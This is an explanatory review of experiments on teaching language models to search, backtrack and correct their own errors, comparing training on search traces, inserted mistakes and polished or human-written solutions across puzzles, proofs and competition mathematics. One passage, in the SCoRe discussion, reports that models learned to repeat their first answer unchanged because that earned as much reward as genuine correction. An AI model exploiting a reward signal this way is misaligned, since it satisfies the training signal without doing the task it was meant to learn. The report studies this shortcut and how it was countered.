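The team trained two copies of a model with 250 million parameters, starting from random parameters so that neither had any earlier training. One copy was trained on the 500,000 search traces, including the 43% that ended in failure, and the other on a polished solution to every one of the 500,000 puzzles. Both were trained for the same number of steps. On new puzzles, the model trained on search traces solved 51.27% and the model trained on polished solutions solved 25.73%. The pattern was similar for targets that were not in either model's training data.

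The model that learned from search traces did better, although it had seen only about 285,000 correct solutions. It did slightly worse than the search programs, but they could rely on a computer for the arithmetic, while the model had to do its own and made about two mistakes per trace on average. It did not simply copy one strategy. The positions it visited overlapped most with those of depth-first search using the sum rule (a score of 0.57 out of 1) and least with those of one of the breadth-first searches (0.27).

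The two models had very unequal chances, however. The one trained on polished solutions wrote three operations and stopped, so it effectively got one guess. The other could write up to 4,096 tokens, enough to try dozens of combinations and recognise a good one, and the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if the correct path appeared anywhere in the text. The experiment shows that a model can learn to search from examples of search, but not whether this uses computing time better than generating more guesses with the model trained on polished solutions.

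Gandhi's team then trained the searching model on its own successes. Three rounds of STaR, with 100,000 correct traces per round, raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A reinforcement learning method that also rewarded shorter traces raised it by about 6. Both versions made fewer arithmetic errors and reached solutions after visiting fewer positions.

The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of puzzles on which the original searches had failed. This result is limited by the fact that each training puzzle came with only one search, and a different one of the 12 strategies might have succeeded. The models solved only about 4% of the puzzles that none of the 12 could solve, but they can't have got those solutions by reproducing any of the searches they were shown.

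### Proofs with instructions to go back

*Learn from Failure* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison on proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The theorems come from intuitionistic propositional logic, which covers statements built from "and", "or" and "implies" and doesn't let a proof assume that every statement is either true or false.

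One example is the theorem that p implies "p or q". The proof starts by assuming p, and the next step is to pick a side of "p or q" to prove. Picking q leads to a dead end because nothing is known about q. The training text then includes a line stating that there is no solution here, with an instruction to return to step 1. Picking p then completes the proof. The backtracking line isn't part of Lean, but the surrounding software recognises it and restores the earlier state.

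The team drew 200,000 theorems at random, each with 16 logical connectives, and had a search algorithm prove them. For each theorem, they produced ten proofs with different failed branches and one clean proof. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on about 110,000 theorems with fairly short proofs, and called the version that learned from failed branches TrialMaster. TrialMaster writes one proof step at a time. After each step, Lean works out what remains to be proved, and the model reads the whole history, including failures, before writing the next step.

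On new theorems with proofs of similar length, practically every method succeeded. On 1,000 theorems with longer proofs, TrialMaster proved 88.7%, while a model trained on clean proofs and used in the same way proved 59.3%.

Most of this gap arises because TrialMaster can return to an earlier step, while the model trained only on clean proofs never writes the line that does so. A step that Lean accepts but that leads nowhere can therefore end the clean-trained model's attempt. An and colleagues also paired this model with an external search program, which took ten candidate steps from it at each point and went back whenever all ten failed. With the best settings, this combination proved 88.4% of the theorems, three fewer out of 1,000 than TrialMaster, but needed 31,101 calls to Lean, 72% more than TrialMaster.

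Learning from failed branches made TrialMaster's search more efficient but hardly increased the number of theorems proved. Even the gain in efficiency is uncertain, because An and colleagues counted only calls to Lean and not the computation needed to run the model. At each step, TrialMaster processes a longer history and generates an entire continuation of the proof, of which the software uses only the first step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this probably takes much more computation than checking a step of propositional logic.

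Another experiment tested whether a model should learn to predict the failed steps. An and colleagues kept the failed branches in the fine-tuning text for the model to read but did not train it to write them, so it practised only the correct steps and the instructions to go back. The success rate dropped from 88.7% to 75.6%. The team thinks that exploring a doubtful branch gives the model a fuller view of the problem. It may also matter that many steps on a failed branch are good steps in some other proof, so not training on them reduces the amount of useful practice.

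### Failures of the learner's own

In both of these experiments, the failed branches came from a search program. Ross and colleagues' work on imitation suggests that a learner needs to see its own mistakes corrected. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Search, Fail, Recover*. After fine-tuning a model on polished solutions, they let it explore, used a program to mark where its attempts had become hopeless, and fine-tuned it to return to the right earlier point. They repeated this cycle several times.

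Their clearest test is a maze in which the model sees only the exits from its present position, so it has no way to detect a wrong turn in advance. After training on polished solutions alone for 300 mazes, a small model solved 3.8% of new ones. When its own failed branches were added to the training data, it solved 76.5%. The setup is close to that of Wei and Kim's proof, in which training on shortest routes does not teach a model the way back from a dead end. The maze task strongly favors training on failed branches, because no amount of skill would let a solver find the exit without wrong turns.

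The advantage was smaller on puzzles where the solver can see everything. In four-by-four Sudoku, the success rate rose from 65% to 82% on puzzles of mixed difficulty and from 48% to 66% on the hardest. In Blocksworld, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a required order, the rate rose from 29% to 50%.

Some of this gain has little to do with backtracking. When Beresnev and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model once on all the data the cycle had produced, it reached only 69% to 74% on the mixed Sudoku puzzles, so much of the benefit came from the repeated rounds of training. In Blocksworld, the model with failed branches solved nearly 700 puzzles that the other model didn't, but backtracking helped in little more than 11% of these. In the rest, it apparently chose better moves from the start, having trained on many more attempts.

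### The same amount of computing

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem that Gandhi's team had left open by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computing to answer with. A model trained on search traces used it to write one long search, while a model trained on polished solutions made many short, independent attempts, and a program checked whether any was right.

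Equal computing is not the same as an equal number of tokens. To write each new token, a language model refers back to all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. For N texts of T tokens each, Qin and colleagues estimate the number of calculations as

N · L · (a·T + d·T(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers in the model, d is the width of each layer, and a is the work per token in a layer that doesn't depend on the length of the text. For their standard Countdown model, one text of 4,096 tokens costs about 40% more than sixteen texts of 256 tokens. A long search therefore has to be better, token for token, just to break even.

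The study also tried to keep everything else equal. It used 500,000 four-number Countdown puzzles and a depth-first search that solved 57% of them. The polished solutions were the solved traces with the failed branches cut out, so both models saw the same number of solved puzzles. The study did the same with about 2.8 million hard nine-by-nine Sudoku puzzles, nearly all of which the search program solved. The models were very small, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, and had no other training.

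On Countdown, repeated sampling from the clean-trained model beat the backtracking model at every compute budget. Its accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling of compute, while the backtracking model gained less and less from searching longer. On Sudoku, the backtracking model did better at every budget. Qin and colleagues tested only 200 puzzles of each kind, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, but the pattern held across several budgets and model sizes.

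Qin's backtracking model solved 102 of the 200 Countdown puzzles (51%) with its full allowance of 4,096 tokens, almost exactly the score of the much larger model in Gandhi's earlier study. Doubts about Gandhi's experiment therefore concern the clean-trained model, which could have done much better than 26% if it had been allowed more than one attempt.

The comparison assumes that a program can recognise a correct answer. When Qin and colleagues instead chose the most frequent answer, the clean-trained Countdown model did only about as well as with a single attempt, partly because many puzzles have several solutions, which split the vote. A backtracking model compares its result with the target in the text it writes, so it doesn't depend on an outside program in the same way.

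### Why copying a search can hold a model back

A model that learns to predict a search trace learns that particular search, including its faults. Qin and colleagues counted how many wrong endings each method reached before it found a solution. The backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the depth-first program. The model trained on clean solutions solved most of the puzzles within ten attempts, far fewer than the program needed, and it succeeded on a different set of puzzles. Its training data contained no bad search to imitate, so it could learn which operations tend to lead to the target.

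This is a reason to reconsider the near-optimality assumption. Polished solutions exaggerate the author's skill, but a learner that can make many attempts with little compute may do better by aiming at that unrealistic standard and sometimes reaching it than by copying a mediocre search.

The team tried other search strategies to improve the training data and found none clearly superior, since those with shorter traces missed more solutions. Training on a mixture of 32 strategies helped, but the model still didn't outperform the one trained on clean solutions. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) instead builds Countdown traces with a modified version of A*, whose scoring rules imitate the strategies of human players. It aims to make the traces informative, even if that makes them longer than necessary.

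The most efficient traces may not be the easiest to learn from. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained to find shortest paths, some on efficient traces and others on inefficient ones. With enough data, both kinds of model came close to perfect accuracy, but those trained on inefficient traces learned sooner to avoid unnecessary steps. This may be because the efficient traces listed equally good options in random order, which made the next step hard to predict.

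Writing out every step can also be wasteful. A person who has 18 and 2 left and needs 16 doesn't write out 18 + 2 = 20 and reject it. Qin and colleagues suspected that full traces discouraged their model from doing such easy work internally, and tested this by leaving the last step of each search out of the training text. The model trained on the shortened traces solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, and did about as well as repeated sampling from the clean-trained model. It solved 41 puzzles that the original had missed, but failed on 19 that the original had solved.

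So at least part of the backtracking model's disadvantage on Countdown came from how the researchers wrote the traces. A good record of human problem solving may not need every step. Solvers' notes skip whatever the solvers can do in their heads, and that may help a learner with similar abilities.

### Larger models and deeper puzzles

A model that only copies a search shouldn't improve with size once it copies the search well. Qin and colleagues saw this on Countdown when they tested four model sizes, from 3 million to 144 million parameters. The backtracking models didn't improve with size, presumably because they were already close to the search program's own score of 57%. The models trained on clean solutions kept improving, and their lead grew.

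On Sudoku, the search program solved nearly every puzzle, so models still had plenty to learn from it, and larger models of both kinds did better. The backtracking model stayed ahead at every size, but its lead shrank as the computing budget grew.

One of the printed Sudoku examples shows why clean solutions are hard to imitate. The program fills five cells by logic alone, then has to guess. It puts a 1 in a cell that could hold 1 or 6, and a 3 in a cell that could hold 3 or 9. Both options for the next cell lead to contradictions, but only after the program has filled in many more cells. It goes back, changes the 3 to a 9, and completes the grid. The polished solution writes 1 and then 9. A model that learns from it has to get the 9 right at once, even though the text leaves out the long chain of consequences that rules out the 3.

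Starting again also takes more work in Sudoku than in Countdown. A four-number Countdown attempt takes three operations, so abandoning one wastes little work. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, and a model that starts over has to fill them all and make every earlier guess correctly again, while a model that can backtrack keeps the part that was right.

Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the depth of the puzzles. They joined two Countdown puzzles, so that the player has to reach an intermediate number with the first four numbers, and then use that number and three others to reach the final target. They did not just add numbers to a single puzzle because that would also have made the search much wider. Five numbers allow 46,080 possible sequences, forty times as many as four. On the joined puzzles, the clean-trained model's lead shrank considerably, and the backtracking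 model overtook it at some budgets.

They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, which reduced the backtracking model's lead when both models had 38 million parameters. With 17 million, the difference was already small and the result was unclear. Depth therefore seems to explain part of the contrast between the two games. Search quality must also explain some of it, since the Sudoku program solved almost every puzzle and the Countdown program failed on 43%.

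A model can also combine one long search with shorter parallel ones. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) trains models to hand parts of a search to parallel threads, because a single stream takes a long time to write and can reach the length limit. It reports better results than purely sequential search under the same limit.

### What reinforcement learning did to each model

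The clean-trained model does rather well in the Countdown experiments described so far. But Qin and colleagues then trained both models further, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on the same puzzles the models had already seen, and the ranking of the two models changed.

The backtracking model improved at every budget. With 4,096 tokens it now solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, about as many as the clean-trained model had solved with repeated sampling before this stage. The programs that wrote its training traces had solved only 57%, so the model was no longer just imitating them. Its mistakes had also become less like theirs. Rewarding correct answers encouraged better search than the traces contained, whereas next-token prediction had only encouraged the model to reproduce them.

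The clean-trained model became much better at solving puzzles on the first attempt (pass@1), reaching a little over 40%. None of the hand-written search strategies could match this with so little computing. But every puzzle it now solved on the first attempt was one it could already solve within 64 attempts before. It had become more reliable on these puzzles and lost much of its variety, so extra attempts mostly repeated the same ideas and brought little improvement, and pass@k for large k got worse.

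Which kind of demonstration is better thus depends on whether reinforcement learning follows. Polished solutions can be the better choice for a shallow puzzle if imitation is the only training and answers are easy to check. Search traces are more useful before reinforcement learning, because a model trained on them already makes second attempts, which can be right and earn a reward. If the model stops after three operations, reinforcement learning can only select among first guesses. These were very small models without pretraining, however, so the contrast may be weaker in a large language model.

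### How much backtracking to include

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, studied this in ordinary pretrained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They wrote demonstrations with an exact number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good position, and fine-tuned the models on these before reinforcement learning. They used Countdown with four to six numbers, full-size Sudoku, and Arc 1D, where the solver sees a few examples of a rule that changes a row of coloured cells and must apply it to a new row. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved at the first attempt after both stages of training.

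| Task | Model | No wrong turns | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc 1D | Llama3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown | Llama3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
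| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku | Llama3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Clean demonstrations worked best for Arc 1D, demonstrations with one wrong turn worked best for Countdown, and those with five or ten worked best for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the demonstrations. The Countdown result also held for a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, which solved 47.6% of the puzzles after training on demonstrations with one wrong turn and 35.2% after training on clean ones.

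Three tasks are few to base a general rule on, and they differ in more than difficulty. In Arc 1D, a solver who knows the right kinds of rule can often pick one by looking at the examples, whereas Sudoku at this level requires guessing. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.0 twice on Sudoku, which shows that training sometimes collapsed, so the exact best number for a given model may be partly luck.

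The two versions again used unequal amounts of compute. On Countdown, the smaller Qwen model wrote about 109 tokens per puzzle after training on clean demonstrations and about 796 after training on demonstrations with one wrong turn. The demonstrations were only a few lines long, so reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to backtrack repeatedly, though each demonstration showed it only once. Cai and colleagues didn't test how the clean-trained model would have done with seven attempts, which would have used about as many tokens.

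When they trained the same model with reinforcement learning alone, it reached 47.9% on Countdown, compared with 38.9% when clean demonstrations came first. The clean examples had apparently taught it to stop too soon, and reinforcement learning didn't undo this. On Arc 1D, however, it reached only 23.4% without demonstrations and 90.1% after clean ones, and on Sudoku it solved nothing without them. Polished solutions can therefore hurt performance on one puzzle and greatly improve it on another, even with the same model and training method.

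Other experiments also suggest that too many failures in the demonstrations can do harm. An and colleagues trained a version of TrialMaster on proofs picked from all ten for each theorem, instead of from the shortest, and its success rate on longer theorems fell from 88.7% to 72.4%. They suspect that the many failed branches lowered the quality of the data. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports a similar effect with long chains of thought written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A smaller model performed better when its training data left out some of the chains that switched direction most often.

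When Beresnev and colleagues trained their models for three passes over the failed branches instead of one, the models became better at choosing where to return to but usually solved fewer Sudoku puzzles. Returning to the right place helps only if the model's next attempt is better. Their software deletes a failed branch from the text once the model abandons it, and a model that can no longer see its mistake may well repeat it. Replacing the branch with a short note on why it failed noticeably raised the number of puzzles solved.

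## Adding mistakes and corrections to correct solutions

Full search traces are long, and a model that imitates them may also learn the faults of the search. An alternative is to insert wrong steps into a correct solution and follow each one immediately with a correction. The resulting text is not much longer than a polished solution, but it shows the model what to write after a mistake.

### Word problems with inserted errors

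Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, added mistakes and corrections to correct solutions of program-generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem lists relations between quantities and asks for the value of one quantity. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty lies in finding an order for the calculations. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of these two numbers. The sum is 30, which becomes 7.

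Models most often go wrong on these problems by starting on a quantity before they have the numbers it depends on, so Ye and colleagues inserted errors of this kind. Before each step, with a probability that they called the retry rate, their program wrote the opening words of a step that was not yet possible, and then a special BACK token. It then drew again, so several false starts could come in a row. With one false start, the solution might begin like this:

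1. Define Central High's film studios as BACK.
2. Define each dance studio's school daypacks as p; so p = 17.
3. Define each film studio's messenger backpacks as W; so W = 13.
4. Define Central High's film studios as B; so B = p + W = 7.

They trained small models from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, and tested them on problems that needed up to 23. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on solutions with more errors saw fewer problems. When half the steps in the training solutions had an inserted error, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 78% to 94%.

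The table gives the percentage of 23-operation problems solved when the question came before the description. The model trained on clean solutions solved 78.3% of them.

| Inserted errors | Retry rate 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps not yet possible | 78.8 | 81.7 | 88.3 | 94.5 |
| Steps not yet possible, hidden from the loss | 82.3 | 84.0 | 90.9 | 93.2 |
| Later steps from the same solution | 79.5 | 88.3 | 82.7 | 54.7 |
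| Any quantity not yet used | 70.7 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 76.3 |

Each figure is the best of two training runs and two ways of generating the answer, so small differences mean little. The improvement at high retry rates is far larger. It also appeared on a harder set, where models trained on problems with up to 21 operations had to solve problems with 32, and accuracy rose from about 84% to 94%.

With real textbooks, no program can identify which steps are impossible at a given point. Ye and colleagues therefore also tried inserting the opening of a later step from the same solution as the mistake, which requires no understanding of the problem. This worked well at a retry rate of 0.1 but did serious damage at 0.5. A likely reason is that some of the copied steps would have been good at the earlier point, so the model learned to abandon good steps.

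### Why the model rarely makes the inserted errors

At a retry rate of 0.2, the models backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. This makes it seem less risky to train a model on text in which half the steps begin with a mistake.

This happens because the errors are spread over many possibilities. Suppose two good steps and eight bad ones could come next, and the retry rate is 0.5. Each good step then has a probability of 25%, and each bad one about 6%. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always writes the most likely continuation will choose a good step every time. If it sampled from the same probabilities instead, it would make a false start half the time.

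The same reasoning explains why Ye and colleagues did not need to exclude the errors from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. When the errors are excluded, the model still reads the wrong words but is not trained to write them. At a retry rate of 0.5, average accuracy over all their tests was 97.7% with the errors excluded and 97.5% with them included. In the TrialMaster experiment on logic proofs, by contrast, removing the loss on failed branches lowered the success rate. The false starts in Ye and colleagues' data are only a few words long and contain no working, so a model has little to gain or lose by learning to write them.

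The models also kept their solutions short. On ordinary test problems, they computed almost no unnecessary quantities, just like the model trained on clean solutions.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

A model may be able to detect a wrong step without being able to correct it. To study this, Ye and colleagues added a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to a model trained only on clean solutions. Just after the model named a quantity, the probe predicted whether that quantity could be computed yet.

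The probe was right for 99% of all quantities, but it recognised only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. The 99% mostly reflects easy cases, but 60% is still high for a model trained on text without errors. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has to process many quantities at once before it names one, and can then focus on the numbers needed for that quantity. By then it has already written the wrong words, and its training text contains no examples of correcting a mistake.

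They then used the probe to correct mistakes. Whenever it flagged an error, they deleted the sentence and had the model generate another, up to ten times per solution. On 23-operation problems with the description before the question, this raised accuracy from 78% to only 80%, whereas training on inserted errors raised it to 95%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting it. Their own results are partial evidence against this, because regeneration helped much more when they replaced the probe with a perfect error detector. Much of the shortfall therefore came from errors the probe missed and from false alarms, which use up retries. Models trained on inserted errors may have become better at detecting errors as well as correcting them.

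### Light fine-tuning and full retraining

Most developers start from a pretrained model and want to add error correction with little compute. A common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to some of them. The addition to a matrix W is a product BA, where B has only r columns and A has r rows. If W is 768 by 768, an addition of rank r = 8 has 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in W itself.

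Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on clean solutions and used LoRA to finetune it on solutions with a retry rate of 0.2. At rank 4, accuracy on the hardest question-first problems fell from 78.3% to 59.4%, or to 73.0% with the errors excluded from the loss. Even at rank 256, accuracy didn't rise above the original 78.3%. Retraining all the weights raised it to 88.6%, about the same as including corrections from the start, but took as many tokens as the original pretraining.

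Their explanation is that after a mistake the model must revise its internal computations to find another way forward, which requires larger changes than reading out an existing error signal. The LoRA rank can't be the whole explanation, since they consider rank 256 almost equivalent to full fine-tuning in a model of this size. But they applied LoRA only to the token embeddings and parts of the attention layers, so the necessary changes may be in the weights that stayed frozen.

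Light fine-tuning has improved self-correction in a model with broader pretraining. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own answer. Across 14 non-reasoning models, the rate of correct final answers was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which shrank this gap by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the gap across the models by 89%.

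These models evidently had some ability to correct errors before Tsui's intervention and needed only a prompt or a little training to use it. Their pretraining text probably included people correcting themselves, whereas Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model whose pretraining data contained no corrections. LoRA may therefore be enough to bring out an existing ability but not to create one.

### Self-backtracking

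Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, used a training format in which the text ends as soon as it has marked the error. For the Countdown puzzle with 3, 4, 6 and 10 and the target 38, a training example could contain 4 × 10 = 40, then the wrong step 40 − 6 = 34, then a "backtrack" token. Software outside the model removes the last step and has the model generate another. Half of the 500,000 training examples had this form, and the rest were complete clean solutions. The training loss excluded the wrong steps. Only a fifth of the wrong steps were unproductive moves like 40 − 6. The rest contained arithmetic mistakes or used numbers that were not available.

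To solve a new puzzle, the model samples N continuations. The software keeps those without a backtrack token as candidates. It takes √N of the others, removes one step from each, and lets the model continue from there, for b rounds in all. It then chooses the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Yang and colleagues call the whole method self-backtracking. It greatly improved the results of two Llama models. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles the models solved when the targets had appeared in training.

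| Training examples and method of answering | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only, likeliest token each time | 28.6 | 34.0 |
| With backtracking, likeliest token each time | 28.9 | 27.6 |
| With backtracking, 32 samples, no return | 70.7 | 60.2 |
| With backtracking, 32 samples, one round of returns | 73.5 | 64.1 |

Most of the gain came from using the backtrack token to filter out bad attempts. Backtracking itself added only three or four percentage points. When the models generated a single answer in the usual way, the backtracking examples made no clear difference to the smaller model and made the larger one worse.

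The comparison also favours self-backtracking, because Yang and colleagues didn't test the clean-trained model with the same sampling and selection. They did try using a separate reward model to choose the best of several samples, but the results got worse as the number of samples grew. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a clean-trained model improved greatly with repeated sampling when a program checked its answers, so part of the gain here may come from sampling and selection rather than from the backtracking examples.

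Fine-tuning on the correct solutions the search found also raised the smaller model's single-answer accuracy by about 40 percentage points in one round.

### Whether corrections transfer to a model's own errors

The main criticism of inserted errors is that they differ from the errors the trained model will make. A model could learn to correct mistakes generated by a program or another model and still fail to correct its own, as the theory of compounding errors would suggest.

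Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in Google's Gemini models. The model answered a question, read an instruction saying that there might be an error, and then answered again without being told whether its first answer was right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on its first attempts and 41.4% on its second, because it often replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

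Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on wrong solutions paired with correct ones. It then scored 52.4% on its first attempts and 54.2% after revising them, but it had mostly learned to leave correct answers alone. The share of problems on which it changed a correct answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 3.6%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first attempts, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own latest attempts.

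Fine-tuning on such pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing programs written by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the fine-tuned model tried to repair its own programs on another test, its score fell from 56.1% before the repairs to 54.3% after them.

Even a model trained on its own attempts may not learn to correct them. Kumar and colleagues found that models often learned to give the best first answer they could and then repeat it with few or no changes. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as making a mistake and correcting it.

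Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages to prevent this. In the first stage, the model gets a reward for a correct second attempt and a penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of

α · (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Repairing a wrong answer therefore earns an extra α, spoiling a correct one costs α, and repeating an answer changes nothing.

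After SCoRe training, the model scored 60.0% on its first attempts at MATH problems and 64.4% on its second. On programming problems, it scored 52.4% and 64.6%. The improvement between attempts on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus. Better first attempts contributed more to the final MATH score than correction did. The model also made these corrections after completing a solution and being explicitly told to correct it, whereas Ye and colleagues trained models to correct themselves partway through.

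In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. One in five training solutions contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by a statement that it was wrong and then the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss.

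On multiplication, accuracy rose by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third. Wu and colleagues then gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some of these errors were inserted, and others came from a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the model-made ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the model-made errors but corrected only 40%.

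Poor imitation of real errors doesn't seem to explain this. For each of 100 real multiplication mistakes per model, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial ones, and in over 95% of cases at least one matched the real mistake exactly. The context in which an error appears may matter more. A model makes its own errors where it rates the wrong step as likely, but it often rates a randomly inserted error as unlikely. It could therefore learn to flag unlikely steps, which would not help with its own mistakes. Consistent with this, when the models wrote that they had made an error but failed to correct it, they almost always repeated the same wrong step.

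The models that Ye and colleagues trained must have corrected some of their own errors, because their accuracy on new problems rose so much. They learned to do this during pretraining, from far more examples, and mainly had to avoid one kind of mistake, which a model can detect just by checking whether the necessary numbers already appear in the text.

### Tests on larger models

But using only a model's own errors is not always best. In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on solutions that break off at the first wrong step, then correct it or start again. Llama3-8B made some of the errors, and GPT-4o deliberately produced others of the kinds such models tend to make. GPT-4o also wrote the corrections.

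Llama3-8B solved 38.3% of MATH after training on about 89,000 of these examples, compared with 31.8% after training on a similar number of clean solutions by GPT-4o. When Pan and colleagues used only Llama's own errors, with about the same number of examples, the score fell to 32.1%, which they attribute to a lack of variety. When they let the wrong solutions continue past the first error, it fell to 22.8%, so how soon the correction comes also matters.

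Clean solutions can still give similar results if developers choose the problems well. DART-Math, which includes more solutions to harder problems, raised the same model to 42.6% with about 91,000 clean examples. A version of LEMMA that also favoured hard problems raised it to 44.8%. The two datasets used different teacher models, so the contribution of the errors is hard to isolate, but choosing harder problems mattered at least as much as adding corrections.

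In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked with reasoning models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, which could already backtrack. They cut off each of a model's failed attempts halfway through, had the same model continue from there several times, and kept the continuations that reached the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the model only on these continuations, with the first half of the failed attempt as context. The smaller model scored 37.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of its own fully successful attempts. The larger one scored 45.3%, compared with 43.3%.

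These gains are small given that the AIME has only 30 problems a year, each worth more than three percentage points. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the first half of each failed attempt contained an error, so some of the examples may involve no recovery. They report that when the smaller model trained only on successful attempts, its score fell from 35.3% to 30.0% as the data grew from 8,000 to 10,000 examples. The score with recovery examples also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%, but it reached 43.3% when the data included a second round of recoveries from attempts that had failed again.

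## Fine-tuning language models on solutions written by people

In most of the experiments on puzzles and inserted errors, a program or another language model wrote the demonstrations, but the complaint about polished mathematics is about solutions written by people. These differ from a reasoning model's chain of thought in at least three ways: they leave out the search, they skip steps the author considers obvious, such as a line of algebra, and their wording, notation and layout are often unlike anything the model would write itself. Any of these differences could make human solutions hard to learn from, but the complaint is correct only if the missing search is the cause.

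Missing search and skipped steps are easy to confuse. A skipped step lies on the path to the answer, so filling it in lengthens the solution without adding the dead ends and backtracking of the search.

### Fifty competition problems

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The team, based mainly at the chip company Nvidia, asked whether a few dozen examples could turn an ordinary pretrained model into a reasoning model. They took 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, such as finding all integer solutions of x² + 2y² = z². Volunteers, all former competitors who had become students, professors or engineers, wrote the solutions.

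The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, on these 50 solutions. They tested it on 256 problems with numerical answers from two American competitions, the AIME and the HMMT. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on solutions to the same 50 problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. QwQ attempted each problem 512 times, and the team kept one correct attempt per problem, choosing attempts of about 3,000 tokens to match the length of the human solutions.

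The volunteers' solutions went through four versions:

1. The volunteers documented their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to copy the style of reasoning models. The results explained more than a textbook usually does.
2. The team divided each solution into stages with fixed headings. It restated the problem, considered a straightforward approach, met an obstacle under the heading "But wait...", tried another approach, and announced that this one worked.
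3. They added a section on special cases near the beginning, because teachers often tell students to try a much simpler version of a problem.
4. They put the steps in an order in which someone might have discovered them. The team had noticed that the human solutions often stated a conclusion before the steps that supported it. A reasoning model would instead find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

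None of these versions worked. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, first averaged over 64 attempts per problem and then counting only the most frequent of the 64 answers.

| Training examples | Number | Pass@1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ's reasoning traces | 50 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Ordinary model solutions, first prompt | 2,499 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Ordinary model solutions, second prompt | 4,953 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
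| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Version 4, edited by a model, first prompt | 50 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
| Version 4, edited by a model, second prompt | 50 | 10.0 | 15.6 |

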